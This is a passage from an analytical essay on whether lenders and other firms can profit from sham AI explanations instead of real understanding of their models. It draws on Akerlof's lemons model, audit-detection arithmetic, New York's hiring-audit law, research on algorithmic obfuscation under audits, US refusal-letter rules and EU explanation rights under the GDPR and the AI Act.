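Real legibility comes out ahead of open opacity here, but theater comes out ahead of both. The figure for trust is generous, since there is little evidence that customers or investors would pay that much for it. But a smaller figure would still leave theater $0.9 million ahead of real legibility, because outsiders who can't tell the two apart pay both the same. Real legibility would come out ahead only if catching errors saved the lender more than $1.4 million, and then the lender would want to understand its model even if outsiders didn't care.

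### A market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how bad products can drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a lemon, or bad car, but a buyer doesn't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. That is too little for the owner of a good car, who keeps it. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less and more owners withdraw, until in the extreme case trade stops.

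Let h be the share of self-explaining lenders that really are legible. If outsiders know h but can't tell which lenders are legible, they will pay each self-explaining lender h × $1.5 million. At h = 60%, that is $0.9 million, which leaves a legible lender $0.1 million worse off than if it had been openly opaque and a sham one $0.8 million better off. As legible lenders give up, h falls, and so does the payment. Once h is below about 7%, the payment no longer covers the cost of the letters, so sham explanations become unprofitable too. If a law still required letters, lenders would keep sending them, but outsiders would have little reason to believe them.

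In a passage quoted in Athenarium's *Cars and lemons*, Akerlof counts both what cheated buyers lose and the honest business driven away as costs of dishonesty. If sham explanations drive out real ones, the harm would include the errors that officers no longer catch.

Lenders might switch faster than this suggests. The seller of a good car can't save money by turning it into a lemon, but a legible lender can dismiss its officers and keep sending letters, which would gain it $0.9 million a year whatever h is.

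One remedy Akerlof discussed is a guarantee. The lender could promise a loan to any refused applicant who fixes the problem named in the refusal letter. This would cost a legible lender little, because the named problem was the real one, but a sham lender would have to lend to people its own system still rated as bad risks. If 2,000 people a year took up the offer and 15% of them defaulted instead of 5%, the 200 extra defaults would cost the sham lender $1 million, slightly more than it gained from sham explanations. If only 1,000 people took up the offer, the sham explanations would still be profitable.

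### How often does someone have to catch it?

Auditors could also make theater unprofitable. It stops paying when

chance of detection × penalty > cost of real legibility − cost of theater − value of errors caught

Sham explanations save the lender $1.4 million a year, before counting the errors that real understanding would catch. If the penalty is $20 million, the chance of detection must exceed 7% a year for the expected penalty to outweigh those savings. Missing the errors costs the lender $0.5 million a year, which lowers the threshold to 4.5%.

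Cheaper legibility would much further reduce the chance of detection needed to deter sham explanations. If the lender had a readable model as accurate as the opaque one and used its $160,000 review scheme, sham explanations would save it only $60,000, and a 0.3% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. With the expensive version, the penalty would have to be about $470 million for a 0.3% chance to be enough.

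Auditors must catch more sham lenders to deter cheating if they also condemn legible ones by mistake. If they wrongly condemned 3% of legible lenders each year, they would have to catch more than 10% of the sham ones, because a lender compares its risk of being condemned if it cheats with its risk if it doesn't. The calculation also assumes that managers know their explanations are false, though a large penalty might persuade a sincere manager to test the software.

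Seven percent can be harder to reach than it sounds, because an auditor has to examine the lender and then notice the problem. New York City had trouble with the second step. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use AI to screen job applicants to have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, and to post a summary of the results. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials reviewed 32 of these audits and found one problem, while the State Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about such tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible.

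If all 17 problems were real, the city noticed about 6% of them. Suppose an agency examined a fifth of all lenders each year and caught 6% of the shams it examined. A sham lender's chance of detection would be about 1.2% a year, and the penalty needed to deter it would be almost $120 million, more than the $100 million its owners have invested. If the agency caught every sham it examined, a $7 million penalty would be enough, so better auditing can reduce the need for large fines.

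### Paperwork kept apart from the work

The New York audits also show how a company can satisfy a disclosure law without revealing much. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 they could find, from 44 published reports. The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, one group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators generally treat anything lower as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law doesn't require any particular result.

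About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applicants' records, which the law allows when too few records exist. One auditor generated the scores with a random-number function. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same success rate. Most reports used real records, but the law lets auditors pool records from several employers, so a company can legally post an audit that contains little or no information about its own hiring.

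Missing information could also hide a problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, so the ratio is 0.9. If another 20 applicants whose sex nobody recorded were all women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 45 out of 120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

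One auditor announced whether tools had "passed", even when it lacked the relevant information for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

However, even a weak law got some employers to publish real information. More than half of the audits (53%) reported at least one ratio below 0.8, an unflattering result that a company would be unlikely to invent.

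Many more employers seem to have published nothing. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report says more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The missing audits don't prove that employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that weigh heavily in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. But according to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the city had particular trouble finding violations when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or post an audit. An employer that says nothing may therefore be safer than one that publishes a bad audit, and it also avoids paying for an audit.

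Sociologists described this kind of compliance long before AI. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organizations often adopt departments, plans and procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they improve the work. These bring legitimacy and resources that help the organization survive. When the official procedures get in the way of the work, the organization separates the two, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, and its members avoid inspecting each other too closely. This doesn't require a plan to deceive anyone, since the lender's compliance department could sincerely try to perfect its letters while the people running the model never read them.

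Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that as auditing spread through British public life, auditors came to examine an organization's systems for checking itself more than the work those systems were supposed to check. Such an auditor would confirm that the lender has a procedure for explaining refusals and that every file contains a letter, but would not rerun an application to see whether the letter was true. Power also warned of the opposite danger, that people would reshape their work to suit the audit. Loan officers, for example, might start refusing applicants only for reasons that are easy to document.

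A 2026 dispute shows what decoupling might look like when firms buy compliance from a supplier. Delve, an American startup, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor describes how well a company protects its customers' data. DeepDelver, an anonymous group of former customers, accused the startup in *Delve* (2026) of producing fake evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions. Corporate Compliance Insights reports the group's claim that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical, including the grammatical errors. Delve denies faking anything and, according to The American Bazaar, says it only supplies templates and passes information to independent auditors, who issue the reports.

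These are allegations, and the reports concern data security, not explanations of AI decisions. If the allegations are true, hundreds of companies gave customers nearly the same document, and former Delve customers exposed this only by comparing notes, with the help of a leaked spreadsheet. Anyone who read only one report would have had nothing to compare it with, just as a refused applicant sees only her own letter.

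### When audits make algorithms harder to read

Stricter audits might seem to be the obvious answer, but they can give a firm a reason to make its algorithm less understandable. Lambin and Raizonville (2025), in *From Black Box to Glass Box*, model a firm whose algorithm may break the law without anyone intending it, and a regulator who audits firms and fines those it catches. The 2022 version, *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, sets out the mathematics. The firm chooses x, how explainable its algorithm is, and p, the probability that the algorithm complies with the law. It wants to minimize

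cost = C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) × m × η(x) × F

C(x) is the cost of making the algorithm more or less explainable than it would naturally be. Ψ(x, p) is the cost of making it comply with the law, which is lower when the firm can understand the algorithm. The rest is the expected fine, F, which the firm pays if its algorithm breaks the law (probability 1 − p), the regulator audits it (m) and the audit detects the violation (η(x)). The regulator chooses m by weighing the cost of audits against the harm they prevent.

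In the formula, explainability can both help and hurt the firm. It makes faults cheaper to find and fix, which lowers Ψ, but it may also help the auditor, which raises η. If the auditor does equally well however explainable the algorithm is, the threat of audits always leads the firm to invest in explainability. If explainability helps the auditor a lot and the firm only a little, the firm will do better by making its algorithm harder to understand, which Lambin and Raizonville call obfuscation.

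In their worked example, the outcome depends on how quickly the auditor's success rate rises with explainability, a slope they call b. The firm obfuscates if

b > η³KF/4

where η is the success rate before the firm changes anything and K is the harm that a violation does to society. They illustrate this with K = 1 and F = 4, which reduces the condition to b > η³. If audits already detect half of all violations, the firm obfuscates when an increase of 0.1 in explainability would raise the success rate by more than 1.25 percentage points. If audits detect 90%, the limit is 7.3 points. A regulator who catches most violations pushes firms to comply, and a firm that expects to comply has less to hide.

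The same logic gives a simple rule when the firm and the regulator are equally good at understanding the algorithm. The equations then imply that the firm invests in explainability if it is more likely than not to be compliant, and obfuscates otherwise. (The 2022 paper gives two-thirds as the dividing line, apparently because of a slip in the algebra.)

Forcing firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are can encourage or discourage investment in explainability. A regulator who sees that a firm has invested heavily may conclude that it probably complies and audit it less, which rewards the investment. But the regulator may also target firms with more explainable algorithms because audits of them are more likely to succeed. Firms that expect this will invest less in explainability.

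When audits backfire, Lambin and Raizonville suggest either leaving firms alone or setting a minimum standard of explainability, though they admit that explainability is hard to define and measure. They add that firms would have a much stronger incentive to explain themselves if they had to prove their innocence. Opacity would then no longer protect them, because an algorithm that nobody could understand would be hard to defend.

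In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) are more sceptical of requiring simplicity. In their model, limiting firms to fully transparent algorithms is inefficient if the best algorithm is complex enough and the firm's interests don't differ too much from the regulator's. They find that audits of complex algorithms can do better. The disagreement is partly about how strongly firms want to misbehave, which probably differs between a lender choosing safe borrowers and one looking for people it can overcharge.

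Sham explanations create a problem that Lambin and Raizonville's model leaves out. In the model, when firms disclose their explainability, the regulator sees its true level. If a lender could fake explainability with convincing letters, the regulator might reward it with fewer audits, and a signal meant to identify compliant firms would then protect noncompliant ones.

### What is harder to fake?

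Even a false reason gives people something to check. Suppose the lender's rejection letter cites $8,000 of credit card debt, but the applicant owes only $800. She can get the record corrected, and her score may rise even if her address mattered more to the decision. A consumer group that collected 500 such letters could look for people with more debt whom the lender had approved. If the lender gave no reasons, the applicant and the group would have no claim to check.

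An auditor who can run the model has a better method, which works even if she doesn't know the true reason for a decision. She can use the test that Spieker and colleagues applied, which compares the effects of the factors an explanation ranks highest and lowest. Sincere explanations failed it up to 26% of the time, whereas random rankings would fail about half the time. Over 100 files, an auditor could easily tell roughly 26 failures from 50.

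A careful cheat would do better than random, for example by blaming debt when debt mattered a little and the address mattered a lot. The auditor could look for this by changing the factors labeled unimportant in the explanation. But Spieker and colleagues found that 26% to 33% of such factors still noticeably affected the prediction or the explanation, even when nobody was trying to deceive. A hidden influence is therefore weak evidence of fraud, but still a good reason to ask about the address.

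Outsiders could also judge institutions more by their results than by the reasons they give. Cofone and Strandburg would use published error rates as a trigger for closer scrutiny. An institution would have to explain any suspicious pattern in its errors, or in how they fall on different groups, and disclose more if necessary. For example, a lender that hardly ever approves a bad borrower but turns away thousands of good ones may have designed its system to limit its own losses and ignored everyone else's.

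Error rates are harder to fake than reasons because other people eventually see the results. If the lender reports that 5% of its borrowers default and the pension fund that bought its loans sees 7%, the fund will ask why. The New York audits show that people can still deceive by choosing which data to use, so someone other than the lender should decide which loans to include. Honest figures can also mislead, especially when they come only from calm years.

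Error rates also leave out refused applicants, unless the lender approves some of them at random. If it approved 200 this way and 15% defaulted, the 30 defaults would cost it $150,000, and the margin of error on that rate would be about five percentage points. A lender is unlikely to do this voluntarily, since it would be paying to find mistakes that mostly hurt applicants.

An opaque lender can publish accurate error rates as easily as a legible one. If investors and regulators asked for error rates instead of reasons, lenders would have less use for sham explanations, but they would also lose one incentive to employ people who understand the decisions.

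## Can a rule that binds every competitor remove the disadvantage?

A lender that pays to understand its decisions may lose business to rivals that don't, but a law could require all of them to do it. American lenders have had to give refused applicants reasons since the 1970s, and European law now gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. These laws are evidence against the argument's fifth premise, that no binding agreement imposes such a requirement on every competitor.

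### When every lender pays

Legibility costs the invented lender $15 a loan. If a law imposed the same $15 on an opaque rival, the lender's disadvantage would disappear:

(a + 15) − (b + 15) = a − b

Here a and b are the two lenders' other costs per loan. The opaque lenders' yearly advantage in the earlier calculation of how fast they would take over would fall from 1.5% to zero, so market shares would stop changing.

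The expense would remain, but lenders could pass it on to borrowers because no competitor could offer a loan without it. If every lender raised its interest rate by 0.15 percentage points and 1% of borrowers decided not to borrow, the hypothetical lender would make 1,000 fewer loans and lose $200,000 a year, instead of paying the whole $1.5 million itself.

However, a law equalizes only the costs it imposes. If it requires a letter giving reasons but nobody checks whether the reasons are true, an opaque lender can comply for $0.1 million a year and keep an advantage of $1.4 million. A mandate therefore protects legible lenders only if it makes lenders understand their decisions rather than just supply reasons for them.

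Mohammadi and colleagues found that letting firms choose whether to meet an official standard of explanation sometimes serves the public just as well as requiring them to. But explanations cost firms nothing in their model, so there is no expense for a mandate to equalize between competitors.

### Fifty years of refusal letters

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and added a right to reasons in 1976. A lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the minimum score.

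The official commentary on Regulation B calls for something close to a faithful explanation. A lender that uses a score must name the factors that actually lowered it, even if the applicant can't see why a factor such as the age of a car matters. But the lender doesn't have to say how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

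It accepts two ways of finding the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The two comparisons can give different answers, as in this invented case:

| Factor | Her points | Average near the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card debt | 20 | 30 | 32 |
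| Time at address | 10 | 15 | 28 |
| Missed payments | 30 | 35 | 38 |

Compared with people near the pass mark, the applicant lost the most points on credit card debt (10), but compared with everyone, she lost the most on time at her address (18). A letter could list all three factors, but on a scorecard with 27 factors, the lender's choice of method could determine which four she sees.

The duty hasn't kept complex models out of American lending. Upstart, an online lender, uses machine learning on more than a thousand variables, and its refused applicants are entitled to reasons too. But legal duties to give reasons seem to have influenced how companies design such models. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, pushed credit bureaus such as Experian and Equifax to work on AI models that produce clearer "reason codes", which are short explanations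 of what lowered a borrower's score.

Many American lenders used readable scorecards for decades, but legal duties may not be the main reason. Bruce Hoadley's large scorecard at FICO predicted as well as anything else he tried, so the company might have kept it even without those duties.

New lenders also kept entering the market. The credit bureau TransUnion found that financial technology companies' share of unsecured personal loans rose from 5% in 2013 to 38% in 2018. The duty to send letters was evidently not much of a barrier, at least for companies with software to write them. But the duty applied nationwide, so we can't compare these lenders with exempt American ones to estimate how many more companies would have entered without it.

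The quality of the reasons is harder to judge. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, warned lenders not to just pick the closest reason on the government's sample form. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be a lawful reason to give. The warning shows that the regulator was worried about plausible but false reasons, but it doesn't show how many letters contained them.

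Private lawsuits are a weak deterrent. In a class action under the Act, punitive damages can't exceed $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. For the invented lender, with $100 million of capital, the limit is $500,000. It would be $0.9 million a year better off giving sham explanations than real ones, so it would not be deterred even if it were certain to pay the maximum. Customers can also recover their actual losses, and regulators can seek larger penalties, but someone first has to discover that the reasons are false.

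American experience is therefore good evidence that a country can require every lender to give reasons for its decisions without destroying the lending market. It is much weaker evidence that such a rule protects lenders that pay to understand their models, because the law lets a lender use a model nobody understands as long as the lender can give specific and accurate reasons.

### A phone contract in Vienna

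European law requires more than a list of factors when a computer makes the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad risk. The agency later told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. The Vienna court hearing her case saw clear signs that this information was false, since the actual assessment had led the company to turn her down.

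The Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a form the person can understand. It might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result, but sending a complicated formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough. The company also can't excuse itself by saying its system is too complex.

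This puts a lender at legal risk if it refuses someone because of her address but tells her the reason was her debt. The lender still has some choice, because there may be many true statements about what could have changed the result, as Bordt and colleagues found with their German borrowers. It might satisfy the court with one that reveals little about its policy.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy protected it from having to say more. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also held that the GDPR doesn't allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever access would reveal a business secret. The procedure also limits the competitive harm, since a judge can check the lender's model without showing it to rival banks.

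The right applies to decisions that rely solely on automated processing, so it mainly affects lenders that fully automate their decisions. A lender whose officers make the decisions may not owe this particular explanation, which slightly favours legible lenders. An opaque lender therefore has a reason to hire someone to approve whatever the computer recommends, but European data protection authorities say such token involvement doesn't exempt the lender. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

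Enforcement was slow. An Austrian federal court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law. The Court of Justice answered the Vienna court's questions more than five years later, and the Vienna court still had to decide what the company must disclose. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long, and a company that knows this has less reason to get its explanations right the first time.

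### A right with an uncertain starting date

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). It applies when a decision relies on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask whoever used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision.

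Unlike the GDPR right, the right in Article 86 can apply when an officer uses a score to make the final decision. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. Together, the two laws could cover both of the invented lender's ways of working, so the lender would find it harder to avoid the duty to explain by adding or removing a reviewer.

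In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the AI Act through an amending law called the AI Omnibus. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the affected uses. The main duties for these uses will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in products such as medical devices, they will apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

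Article 86, which gives people the right to an explanation, does not appear to have been postponed. The delay covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and the European Commission's *Article 86* page places the article in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) says the Omnibus kept the general starting date of August 2, 2026, except for provisions with their own dates. On a plain reading, people have had the right since that date.

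Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, but the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. A lender could argue that nobody has the right before December 2027, because no system is legally high-risk until then. A rejected applicant could reply that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted that result. Both arguments are reasonable, and courts have had little chance to settle the matter because the right is so new.

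An applicant who has the right may not know that she can use it. Those who use high-risk systems will have to tell people about this right, but Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* reports that the duty has a grace period.

Another exemption could last much longer. The Act exempts systems already in use when the high-risk duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private lender that installed an opaque system in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for as long as it made no significant design changes, while a competitor that launched a new design two months later would have to comply immediately.

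The competitor could avoid the rule by buying the older system, since the exemption covers further copies of the same type and model. The rule could therefore encourage lenders to use the same ageing system, which would make them more likely to fail together. This incentive may be weak in lending, where a model that nobody updates will gradually become less accurate.

### Small lenders and foreign ones

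A rule can apply to every lender and still cost some of them much more per loan. Suppose lawyers, documents and an outside audit cost every lender $500,000 a year. A bank with ten million loans pays five cents a loan and the invented lender pays $5. A newcomer with 5,000 loans pays $100 each, half of the $200 it earns on a loan. Such a rule would protect the invented lender from opaque rivals, but it would also make it harder for newcomers to compete with large banks.

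Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that, within a week of the GDPR taking effect in 2018, websites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. The supplier market became 17% more concentrated, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share, though these effects had faded by the end of the year. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that the law drove about a third of apps from the Google Play store and halved the number of new ones. Both studies measured the effect of the whole privacy law, so they don't show how much a duty to explain decisions would contribute.

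Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small firms, but this can weaken enforcement. The Omnibus lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system. It also caps many fines for slightly larger companies, called small mid-caps, at a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. For large companies, the cap is whichever is higher. For a small mid-cap with €100 million in turnover, the maximum fine for breaking the main high-risk duties falls from €15 million to €3 million. If breaking them saved the company €0.9 million a year, the chance of punishment needed to deter it would rise from 6% to 30%.

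Foreign competitors are less of a problem if they want to sell in the country that makes the rule, because the rule can bind them too. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, and the AI Act, according to the law firm Cooley, covers companies anywhere that place AI on the EU market. If complying cost a foreign lender $500,000 a year and it earned $200 a loan, it would need more than 2,500 European loans a year to justify staying. If it left, it would no longer compete with European lenders for those borrowers.

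The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the influence of European rules outside Europe the Brussels effect. A company may follow EU rules everywhere if the European market is too valuable to leave and running two versions of its product is too expensive. A lender can easily use one model in Vienna and another in São Paulo, so Europe's rules will probably not change how it treats Brazilians. A European lender that used its legible methods in Brazil would still be at a disadvantage there.

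An AI developer has more reason to build one version for the whole world, because training a large model is expensive. But it can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its Llama models in 2024, citing uncertainty about European regulation. A large market has power over foreign companies because they want to sell there, which gives it no power over a rival army.

### Do countries compete by relaxing their rules?

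If strict rules drive business away, governments may compete to have looser ones. This happened with American limits on interest rates. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that a national bank could charge customers in other states whatever rate its home state allowed. South Dakota removed its limit in 1980, Citibank moved its credit card business there, and Delaware soon changed its law too. States with strict limits could no longer enforce them against banks that lent from elsewhere.

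The same banks still had to give refused applicants reasons, because that duty came from federal law and applied in both South Dakota and New York. Competition between states thus undermined limits on interest rates but not the duty to give reasons, because banks could escape only the limits by moving. They also had much less to gain from escaping a duty to send letters.

Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that national governments also benefit from opacity. Tran studies South Korea, Singapore and India, which have advanced technology and ties to both the United States and China. In Tran's account, nobody can fully verify what advanced AI systems do, so these countries gain influence by delaying commitments, cooperating selectively and offering trusted ways to check AI from outside.

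"Opacity" refers to several different things in the argument, including a neural network that people can't read, a company's secrecy and a government's reluctance to choose between two powers. South Korea's bargaining power over computer chips comes largely from making so many of them. Its delay in choosing sides doesn't show that a country gains by letting its banks or ministries make decisions nobody can explain. Tran also says the paper does not offer a full causal theory.

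Singapore's success may even suggest that legibility helps institutions compete. Tran attributes its influence partly to certification, independent audits and clear procedures, which companies and governments value because they can't inspect the models themselves. If Tran is right, Singapore competes by making its institutions easier to trust, although the AI systems they oversee remain opaque.

Tran has more direct evidence of pressure on European rules. In a 2022 survey, half of AI startups expected the AI Act to slow innovation, and 16% were considering stopping AI development or moving abroad. But they answered before the Act was final, and companies that might face a new law have a reason to make it sound harmful. A company can also consider moving and then stay, so a count of the companies that left would be more informative.

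The Omnibus is a better test because the EU did postpone its rules. The official reasons are that technical standards were late, national authorities were not ready, and keeping the original date could have made compliance much more expensive. These practical problems could have delayed the rules even if no other country had been developing AI. But the Omnibus also mentions competitiveness, and officials worried about foreign rivals would have had good reason to stress the practical problems. If the standards and authorities are ready by December 2027 and the EU postpones the rules again, competition will be the more likely explanation.
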